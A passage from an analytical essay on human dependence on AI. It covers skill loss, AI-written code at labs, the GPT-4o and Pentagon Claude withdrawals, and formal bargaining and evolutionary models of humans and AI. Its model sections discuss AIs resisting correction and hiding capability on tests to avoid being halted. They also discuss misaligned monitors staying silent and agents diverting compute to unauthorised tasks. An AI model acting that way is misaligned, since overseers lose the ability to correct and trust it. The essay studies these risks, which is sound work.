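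These rates measure potential harm, because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone did afterwards, or whether they would have reached the same view by talking to a friend. They also leave out most of the reliance that matters for skills. Sharma and colleagues found severe signs of dependence on Claude in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, but a programmer who accepts code every day without understanding it would probably show none of these signs.

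Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. This makes the problem harder to correct, because a company that trains its model on users' approval could unintentionally make such conversations more common, as happened with flattery. These conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell why. People may have started to bring more personal questions to Claude, or different people may have started using it.

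### Code that AI writes at the laboratories

The companies that develop AI rely on it unusually heavily, and they employ some of the people best able to check it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI's share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers at Google review the AI-written code.

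People may not need to write code if they review it well, but the amount of code makes that difficult. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Suppose an engineer used to spend two hours a day checking 200 lines, or 36 seconds a line. With 1,600 lines to check in the same time, she has 4.5 seconds a line. Even if she spent eight hours a day only on review, she would have 18 seconds a line, half of what she had before.

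Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once AI can write code faster than people can read it. A company in that position can slow down, review less, or have AI do the reviewing. Anthropic already has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change. Staff tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is an improvement, but it may overlook some of the mistakes that Claude tends to make when writing code.

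Some of the evidence that people can safely check AI's work less depends on how carefully they check it now. Anthropic's staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, which Anthropic treats as a sign of better code. Interventions would also become rarer if staff stopped looking closely. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier, but another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. One criterion was that the user had not needed to correct anything, so a task with an unnoticed error could count as a success.

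Other tests leave little doubt that Claude has improved. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the faster version has to pass fixed checks. The best model made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

One Anthropic employee said they had not written code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Two remarks are weak evidence about a whole company, but the second describes a loss of understanding, which matters more for control than being out of practice at writing code.

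People could also lack a fallback even if they kept all their skills. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic has people who know how to do such work, but not enough to match Claude's speed. A company that builds software this fast may end up with more than its staff could maintain without AI, much as each repair at Çatalhöyük left the residents with more to maintain.

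### What it means that people steer 88% of changes

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, examined how much of its own research AI had automated. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly sped up the research process as a whole, but that some parts were becoming automated while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

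The figure is good evidence that AI agents could not yet do most of this work alone. It is much weaker evidence of oversight, because it describes how people took part in making changes, not how well they checked them. A person can steer a change, whether by redesigning it or by typing one sentence, without anyone understanding the finished code. An engineer might also check every line of a change that an agent made alone.

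The percentage also counts every change equally. The other 12% could be spelling corrections or parts of a safety system, and mistakes in these would have very different consequences. The percentage could stay at 88% while the number of changes grew eightfold and people spent less time on each one.

The 88% measures how much the laboratory's AI systems depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop needing people, so the figure is reassuring for now. But Egypt's farmers had little control even though they were needed, and engineers can be essential and still approve work they do not understand.

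The need for people may not last. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps to design, train and debug its successors. His claim is hard to reconcile with the October report's finding of no significant acceleration, unless much changed within weeks or he was describing help with particular steps. The October report is better evidence because it was an attempt to measure the effect.

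Figures from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show how quickly the need for people can shrink. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

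The averages combine very different results. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, in which a new model learns from data, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. So agents have already taken over much of the monitoring of training runs, though the people who receive their reports still decide what to do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use agents so much that the computing costs up to $23,000 a day.

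### Who judges the research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to enlarge, pause or release a system. These decisions matter most for control. But if agents know more about the experiments than the researchers do, the researchers could have only what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide without effective control over the decisions.

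Anthropic has some early evidence that models are getting better at suggesting what researchers should do next. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which was given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison favours the models, since it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Even so, researchers who see suggestions improve at this rate will have good reasons to accept more of them, and will then get less practice at choosing for themselves.

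For now, AI research needs people who can tell a good result from a bad one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. AI agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the agents had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", and a laboratory that could no longer evaluate such claims might believe them.

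Agents do much better when success is easy to measure. In another Anthropic experiment, agents looked for ways a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do, and the agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' solution also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and someone had to know enough to check whether it would.

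### When a missing skill weakens control

Programmers may stop writing code by hand, just as most stopped writing machine code once compilers could produce it. If people can still read what AI writes, test it and recognise a bad design, they lose little control by no longer typing it. But a compiler only translates instructions that a programmer has already written in full, whereas an AI agent also decides what many of the instructions should be. People therefore have more to check and need to be able to find errors, the skill in which Shen and Tamkin's programmers fell furthest behind.

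Today's senior engineers learned to find errors by writing code themselves for years. If newcomers do not, a company could lose this skill through staff turnover, even if no individual engineer's ability declines. Suppose all 100 of a company's engineers learned to program without AI. Each year 15% of the engineers leave, whatever their background, and the company replaces them with people who have always relied on AI. After five years 44 of the original engineers remain, and after ten years 20. The company still has the same legal rights over its systems, but four fifths of its engineers might be unable to tell when to use those rights.

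The company could act before that happens. It could teach newcomers with tools that give hints before answers, or have them write some code by hand. It might also need only a few specialists who understand the code in depth, if they have time to examine the most important parts. Twenty experts, for example, may be enough to check the design of a safety system but far too few to check everything the company produces.

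Experienced people present a different problem, because they may have the skill and not use it. Regular practice without AI may not be enough to solve this. The Polish doctors already had days without the software, and worked without it in nearly half of their examinations after it arrived. If the software did cause their detection rate to fall, that much practice did not prevent it. Hospitals that schedule days with the software off would also have to measure how well doctors do on those days, since a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually has no way of knowing it.

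## What happened when AI models were withdrawn

Withdrawing an AI system is the most direct test of whether people can manage without it. A hospital can test this for a day at a time, but two recent withdrawals were meant to be permanent. OpenAI removed a popular model from ChatGPT in August 2025, and in February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI formally controlled its product and the government could choose its own software, but the time each withdrawal took and the losses it caused are better evidence of effective control.

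### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some people had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so, 190 days after first removing the model.

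OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. By January the company had improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic they were. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI wanted to concentrate on the models that most people used.

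That share is small, but it amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, it also understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it. For example, if 5% of users paid for a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. The figure also describes January, when people had to select GPT-4o themselves. The first withdrawal affected far more people because it removed ChatGPT's default model.

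The protest clearly changed OpenAI's plans, but attachment was only part of the reason, since some users wanted time to adapt their work. Keeping GPT-4o in ChatGPT for a few more months may also have cost OpenAI less than losing subscribers. It was still running the model for software developers through a separate paid service, and continued to do so after February. The delay shows that users can make a developer postpone a withdrawal that isn't urgent. It is poor evidence of what OpenAI would do if it found that a popular model was dangerous and had to remove it the same day.

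OpenAI made the second withdrawal easier by building some of what people missed about GPT-4o into its replacements. This reduced people's dependence on GPT-4o but may have preserved their dependence on warm conversation with an AI system. The replacements did not last long either. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, feedback about GPT-4o helped shape GPT-5.1, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026.

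Users had much less control than the company. They could complain or cancel, but they had no right to keep the model. Shortly before the retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had begun building their own versions of it. Anyone who knew how to use OpenAI's developer service could also still reach the original there, for as long as the company chose to offer it.

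### Six months to stop using Claude

The US government had built Claude into some of its work much more deeply. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over limits that Anthropic placed on military uses, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, six months to phase them out. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department's chief information officer told its branches on 5 March to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, or by about 1 September.

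Most civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. They could do this partly because they were using Claude for work that could wait or be done in other ways. According to FedScoop, some of these uses were reports and charts at the Department of Commerce, a trial of Claude for coding at a national laboratory, and document summaries at Customs and Border Protection. The court record shows when agencies cut off access, but not how much slower the work became. At the Department of Health and Human Services, managers did not tell staff to work out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives until after the president had announced the ban.

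The Pentagon had no ready alternative. Until shortly before the order, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, recalled "a whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised how much they might depend on one supplier. The military was also using Claude in its operations in Iran. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, estimated that it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

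The government therefore needed Anthropic's help to stop using its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order called the company a risk to national security but also required it to keep providing its services for up to six months. Anthropic could not have cut the military off overnight, because it could not access or shut down a model running on the department's systems. The users of GPT-4o had no such protection, since ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls. But a supplier also cannot update a copy it cannot access, and the department would have needed a newly trained model to keep up with its rivals.

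### What was hard to replace

Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who have learned to rely on the old one takes much longer. A Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026) describes other obstacles. The data software company Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, because it had built many of the system's prompts and automated steps with Claude's coding tool. Staff elsewhere would lose the AI agents they had created to search large collections of data. The chief executive of a security contractor expected that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

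An official told Reuters that staff had gone back to searching some large datasets by hand in programs such as Excel. This was slow, but it worked because staff still knew how to use these older tools.

Some Pentagon staff delayed the change because they were in the middle of building automated tasks with Claude, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. Part of the delay therefore reflects what people expected or preferred rather than technical difficulty.

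| Step | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange one model for another | Minutes | Description of the technical change |
| Block access at civilian agencies | Hours to about a week | Court record |
| Begin moving operations in Iran | More than a month | Official's estimate in March |
| Certify a replacement system | 12 to 18 months | Contractor's estimate in March |
| End the Pentagon's use of Claude | About seven months | News reports in October |

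In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, after the deadline had passed, Michael estimated that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work and said it had moved Maven months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

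The department finished about five weeks late, but much sooner than the estimate for certification suggested. It may have sped up its approvals, or the estimate may have been too high for most systems. Either way, it was able to stop using a model it had built into military operations, and the disruption was manageable.

It is harder to establish how disruptive the change was. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that it had had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as replacements, along with models that anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. Both men had reasons to describe the change as a success. Michael helped bring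 it about, and Palantir sells software that lets customers switch between models.

Their account also conflicts with the complaints from March, when a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts could be right, because AI companies released several new models in the months between. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to restrictions on the government's AI platform, which did not let people build agents or connect it to their email, so this is weak evidence that the replacement models were worse.

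### Where the phase-out stands

The withdrawal has continued despite a court ruling in Anthropic's favour. On 27 August the district court found the government's measures against the company unlawful but left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, made under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon would not have to resume using Claude.

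But the government had not entirely given up Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. According to news reports cited in the district court's order, the National Security Agency and NASA started using it that month, during the phase-out. In August the government was still discussing further work with Anthropic on Mythos. A supplier is easiest to replace when rivals offer something nearly as good, and officials evidently thought Mythos could do something their other models could not.

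### A law that requires a plan for leaving

The Pentagon looked for a way to leave only after deciding to, but European Union law requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to plan their exit in advance. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since 17 January 2025, they must have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A function counts as critical or important if its disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances or its ability to keep serving clients.

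Article 28 of the act requires a firm to be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, breaking financial regulations or giving its clients a worse service. Its plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would remove its data and move the work to another provider or back in-house. The firm also needs emergency measures to keep operating if the provider fails. The contract must include a transition period in which the provider continues the service while the firm moves.

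More detailed European Commission rules require a separate written plan for each such contract. Each plan must allow for long interruptions, poor service and an unexpected end to the contract. It must also be realistic, with a timetable that fits the contract's notice period and other termination terms. For example, a bank that would need seven months to move, as the Pentagon did, could not rely on a contract that gave it only three months.

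Firms must test their plans sufficiently and review them from time to time, but the act does not prescribe a method, and what counts as sufficient depends partly on a firm's size and risks. Managers who talk through a plan in a meeting can check that another provider exists and that the contract allows enough time to switch. They are less likely to discover that hundreds of automated steps work only with the present model, or that staff have forgotten how to do a task by hand. To find that out, they would have to run some real work on the alternative, preferably without warning the staff.

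The act covers many AI services without naming them. It defines technology services as digital and data services that a provider supplies to users through computer systems on an ongoing basis, which includes an AI model that a bank uses over the internet. The bank will probably need an exit plan for a model that screens payments for fraud, but it won't need one for a model that drafts the staff newsletter. It is less clear whether the act covers a model that the bank downloads and runs on its own machines, because there may be no outside company providing a continuing service.

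These plans can each be sound but fail when many firms use them at once. Suppose ten banks each need 10 units of computing from the same AI provider, and all name the same rival as their alternative. If the rival has 20 units to spare, it could take on any two of the banks, but if the provider collapsed, it could not serve the other eight. The act addresses part of this problem by having European supervisors oversee the technology providers that the financial sector relies on most. It also requires firms to consider, before they sign a contract for a critical function, whether they could easily replace the provider.

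### Changing models and doing without AI

Neither OpenAI's users nor the Pentagon had to give up AI. People who lost GPT-4o could talk to GPT-5.2, and military staff who lost Claude could use ChatGPT or Grok. These cases are good evidence that people can stop depending on a particular model within months, but very little evidence about dependence on AI in general, which remains even when every model has a substitute.

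Sankar said that planning a thousand strikes in a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. If two weeks means ten working days of eight hours, the work has fallen from 4,000 hours to 4. Replacing Claude with another model keeps that saving, but without any AI the department would need a thousand times as many hours of work or would have to plan far fewer strikes. The figures come from a company that sells the software, but even if the true saving were a tenth as large, the department could not easily find enough people to do the work without AI.

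Replacing one AI model with another is like a farmer sowing barley instead of wheat, while doing without AI is more like going back to foraging. Returning to foraging was easiest for small groups who still had the skills and enough wild food nearby.

Having several suppliers protects customers by giving each supplier less power over them, much as Egyptian farmers were harder to tax when they could make a living elsewhere. When the Pentagon had only one model for classified work, the model's supplier could make demands that were hard to refuse. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake whatever one thought of the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind its competitors. His remedy was to obtain several models.

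That remedy may deepen dependence on AI in general. A manager who can change models in a few weeks has less reason to pay for staff who can work without one. While the Pentagon was phasing out Claude, one official told Vincent about refusing to look at any work that the team had not run through AI at least once. The official sensibly wanted people to learn a new skill, but if everyone follows the same rule for years, fewer people will practise doing the work unaided.

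Having several suppliers also helps less if they can fail at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. Suppose a bank has three AI providers, and each is unavailable on 1% of days. If the failures are unrelated, all three will be down on the same day only once in a million days. But if half of each provider's failures come from a data centre that all three use, the bank will have no AI on at least 0.5% of days, or nearly two days a year. Substitutes would not help at all if every leading model had the same dangerous flaw, or if governments decided to halt the use of advanced AI for a time.

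The paper does not treat delegating work to AI as a loss of control by itself, because people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the system. Whether they can replace it depends on what else could do the work. Another AI model is enough if the problem is a bad supplier, but if all the models share the problem, the replacement has to be people or simpler software.

Such a fallback can be slower than AI. Suppose an office of ten people handles 1,000 cases a week with AI, and each person could handle 20 without it. If 15% of the cases are urgent, the staff could do those 150 by hand and let the rest wait, so the office could switch its AI off for a week. Then the office uses its AI to double its caseload without hiring anyone. It now has 300 urgent cases a week but can still handle only 200 by hand. The office can no longer do without AI unless it hires five more people or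 turns cases away, even though nobody has lost a skill or decided to give up the fallback.

An exit plan that only names another AI provider would not reveal this change. The European act calls for emergency measures but does not require a firm to keep people who could do the work without AI. A firm could check for itself by switching off every model for a day and counting the urgent cases still waiting at the end.

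## Models of humans and AI that need each other

In June 1863 the New Zealand newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the future novelist Samuel Butler. Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the earth and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would need people to build, feed and repair them.

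Butler was at least partly joking, but he saw the weak point in his own argument, which was that machines would depend entirely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves. He thought machine reproduction was a remote prospect. But he then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, it proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". People who could not destroy their machines would have formal but not effective control of them.

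The comparison with animals is also less comforting than Butler made it sound. The animals he says people treat kindly include cattle and sheep, which people kill for meat. An owner who needs an animal has a reason to keep it alive and productive, but may have no reason to let it live well.

Two papers from November 2026 model Butler's suggestion mathematically. Mohseni uses bargaining theory to work out what people could get from AI by trading with it. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology use the theory of natural selection to work out whether AI systems that help people would outlast those that don't.

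### What people can get by trading

The terms of a bargain depend on what each side would have if the talks failed, which economists call the disagreement point. That outcome can be much worse than the no-interaction baseline, in which the two sides never met. For example, villagers whose population has outgrown the supply of wild food will starve without grain. If one person controls the grain, the villagers will accept almost any terms better than starvation, including terms their foraging ancestors would have refused. A peaceful deal can therefore leave people worse off than they were before the other side existed.

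In Mohseni's model, people and AI divide a fixed amount of resources. Each side acts as a single party, and the AI behaves as if it had its own goal.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ (independence) | The fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people, from 0 to 1 |
| κ (capability) | How much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources |
| α (alignment) | The weight the AI gives to people's welfare rather than its own goal, from 0 to 1 |
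| x̄ | The smallest share of resources that keeps people doing the work the AI needs |
| x_h | The share that makes people as well off as they were before AI |

People's welfare from a share *x* of resources is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 4, a quarter of the resources gives them the same welfare, because 4 × 0.25 = 1, so x_h is 0.25. Let x̄ be 0.1.

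An AI with no alignment (α = 0) trades only if it gains. Without people it achieves κθ, and with a deal it achieves κ(1 − *x*), so it will give people any share *x* smaller than 1 − θ. People gain only from a share larger than x_h, and the AI gets their full help only if the share is at least x̄. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if θ is below 1 − max(x̄, x_h), which is 0.75 in this example.

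If θ is 0.6, the AI will give up as much as 40% of the resources, and anything between 25% and 40% leaves both sides better off. If θ is 0.8, it will give up at most 20%, and people's welfare falls to 0.55. The AI's capability, κ, makes no difference because it multiplies what the AI achieves both with a deal and without one. Even a very capable AI could therefore be a good trading partner if it needed people enough.

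This condition is stricter than the one implied by a familiar economic argument. The writer Noah Smith has argued that many people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than people at every task, because the amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that such jobs would show only that people add something to what AI produces. To stay as well off as before, people must add more than the share they need to live on.

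Even when a good deal exists, people may not get it. If the AI holds nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people only enough to keep them working or to match what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. In the example, a tenth of the resources gives people a welfare of 0.33, about half of what they had before AI. They would have to accept this if they would lose half or more of their former welfare in a breakdown, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. Egypt's farmers were in a similar position. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values, and a deal that would benefit both sides existed in 62% of them. An unaligned AI agreed to such a deal in 37%. These figures depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities, but they illustrate that people can be needed and still receive little.

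People can also bargain with threats. An AI that needs nothing from them would still leave them a quarter of the resources if they could otherwise destroy more than a quarter of its output. But the threat weakens as AI becomes more capable. If people can destroy half a unit of output, that is half of the AI's maximum output when κ is 1 but a twentieth when κ is 10. Mohseni recommends preserving people's ability to do such damage, because it is the only leverage they would have once AI stopped needing them.

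Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices could protect people instead. In this model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. Diversion makes the remaining capacity more valuable in production, which discourages further diversion. But if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that affects everyone, production becomes less rewarding and agents have less reason to stop diverting. The economy can then settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their main answers implied a single, fairly low level, but such estimates are weak evidence of how much AI agents would divert.

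### When AI has no need of people

At θ = 1, every unit of resources that people keep is a loss to an unaligned AI, so only alignment can make the AI prefer to leave people as well off as before. Giving them the share x_h takes κx_h units from the AI's goal and produces 0.63 units of human welfare. With κ = 10, that is 2.5 units, so the AI must value a unit of human welfare about four times as much as a unit of its own goal. In general, α must be at least κx_h/(κx_h + 0.63).

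| Capability (κ) | Least alignment under any kind of bargaining | Alignment needed if the AI holds nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The individual numbers mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure welfare and goals. The rise towards 1 occurs whatever the units, but it requires an assumption that Mohseni calls insatiable goals. Under this assumption, as AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to its value to people. An AI that designs medicines might need only a limited number of laboratories, while one that tries to prove as many theorems as possible could always use another data centre.

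Mohseni also solved the model without assuming insatiable goals. Alignment of 0.9 or more was necessary in 42% of the combinations with insatiable goals and in none without them. The limit on trade did not change. It is therefore much safer to claim that people would need some alignment once AI could manage without them than to claim that they would need nearly perfect alignment.

Growth could reduce the share of resources that people need. If *s* rose from 4 to 400 while κ rose from 1 to 100, people would need only 0.25% of the resources, and the least alignment would stay at 0.28. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that it would continue indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce how much they need only up to a point. Growth also gives an unaligned AI no reason to leave people even 0.25%.

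An AI that did not need people might leave them alone. The mutualism would be over, but people would keep what they had before, and Mohseni agrees that they would be no worse off. The danger comes from competition for the same resources. An AI that outbids people for land and energy can make them poorer without attacking anyone, as in Kulveit and colleagues' account of rising prices.

Suppose people value not only consumption but also the ability to correct AI, and no amount of goods would make up for losing that ability completely. An AI with a goal has a reason to resist correction, so people stay above their old level of welfare only if the AI is aligned enough to accept correction. If people give control 30% of the weight in their welfare and full control leads to a correction 30% of the time, the required alignment can be as high as 0.5. If better oversight raises the correction rate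 to 90%, the figure rises to 0.75. This result holds even if the AI's goals are not insatiable, and it implies that more effective oversight gives AI more reason to resist that oversight.

Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria. Mohseni replies that in these cases the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job the mitochondrion had done. Farm horses were likewise safe only until tractors could do their work. Wheat has never faced this danger, because nobody has found a way to replace all the staple crops at once.

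### Sanctions and scarce inputs

Companies copy some AI systems and retire others, so aligned systems also have to compete with misaligned ones. Suppose aligned systems leave a quarter of their resources to people, misaligned systems keep everything, and systems that keep more multiply faster. Misaligned systems then spread unless penalties take more than a quarter of their resources on average. If monitors catch 40% of misaligned systems and take half the resources of each one caught, the average penalty is 20%, and misaligned systems still spread. Catching 60% raises the average penalty to 30%, and they die out.

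The result changes if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors report nothing. With a 60% detection rate at the start, misaligned systems still die out if they make up less than a sixth of the population, but take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population they watch.

Boudry and Friederich's view that developers breed AI rather than letting it evolve fits this model. Mohseni counts it as a sanction when a developer retires a system or a customer leaves it. The disagreement is then about whether developers and customers together impose a large enough loss, and nobody has measured that loss.

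AI's dependence on humans benefits only those who control something it cannot get elsewhere. If several groups can supply what AI needs, they will undercut each other until they all receive no more than they would without a deal. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls computing. This group stays above its old level with no alignment until θ exceeds 0.92, while everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to do so when θ is only 0.5. The example assumes that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. Without those assumptions, they would also need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

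That matters for proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. The controls could preserve human leverage but do little for most people, much as control of a granary gave power to the ruler and not to the farmers. Mohseni similarly argues that if AI remains an obedient tool, people are bargaining with its owners, and α measures the owners' concern for everyone else. Laws could also protect people, but someone would have to enforce them after people have lost their leverage, so the protection would depend on whether the enforcer is aligned with people's interests.

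### Stopping in time

People could halt AI development while they still had the power. A halt can be wasteful, because both sides might gain from continuing if the AI could promise people a fair share later. But people have little reason to trust that promise if the AI will soon be able to outwit whoever enforces it. In an example with many possible futures, people made a wasteful halt in 65% of them when the AI had no alignment and in 86% when alignment (α) was 0.8. Moderate alignment made halting more common because it gave people a better present deal to protect. The wasteful halts disappeared only when α rose above about 0.995. Mohseni recommends building ways now to bind AI to future terms, because terms set later will reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

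People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they halt every AI they know is highly capable, a capable AI does better by performing badly on tests. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 units to the AI and testers detect 30% of attempts to hide ability. Hiding then gains the AI 7 units on average, so it does better by hiding unless hiding sets it back by 7 units or more. The same reasoning applies to an aligned AI, so catching an AI hiding its ability would not prove that it was misaligned. For this reason, Mohseni advises against basing a decision to halt on capability alone.

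### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao model lineages, which are families of AI systems that share the same trained model and infrastructure. The systems don't need to bargain or plan. In each cycle of training and use, a copy can spend all its earnings on making more copies or spend some on a service to people. Lo and Zhao define alignment as the fraction of copies that provide the service.

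Occasionally a problem that affects every copy, such as a flaw in the model or a loss of power, causes the whole lineage to fail. In a normal cycle, a copy that helps nobody leaves 2 copies, and a copy that helps people leaves 1.8. After a failure, people restore only the copies that helped them, so a lineage in which no copies help disappears. Over 20 cycles with one failure, a lineage in which half the copies help ends up about 40% larger than one in which they all do, because it grows faster in normal cycles and still has copies that people will restore. Helping people therefore works like insurance, slightly slowing growth in most cycles but allowing the lineage to recover after a failure.

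The insurance works only if people can tell which copies helped. If they restore all copies equally, helping takes effort and brings no advantage, however much AI depends on people. A thriving human population would benefit all AI lineages equally, including those that contributed nothing. Butler overlooked this problem. Early farmers had solved it for wheat without meaning to, because they sowed grain from the plants that held on to it.

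With accuracy *a* (the chance that people restore a helpful copy and refuse an unhelpful one), failure probability *p* and cost of helping *c*, selection favours a helpful share of

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a* + *h*)/(2*a* − 1)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Here *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The table uses a failure in 5% of cycles and a cost of 10%.

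| Accuracy of people's choices | AI's ability to restore itself (*h*) | Share of copies that help people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
| 80% | 0 | 18% |
| 74% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.2 | 14% |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0 |

Helping disappears well before AI can restore itself as well as people can. If failures happened in only 2% of cycles, helping would disappear at *h* = 0.2, however accurate people were. Better reliability therefore has the same effect as greater independence, because a lineage that seldom fails has little need for insurance against failure.

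### How the insurance loses its value

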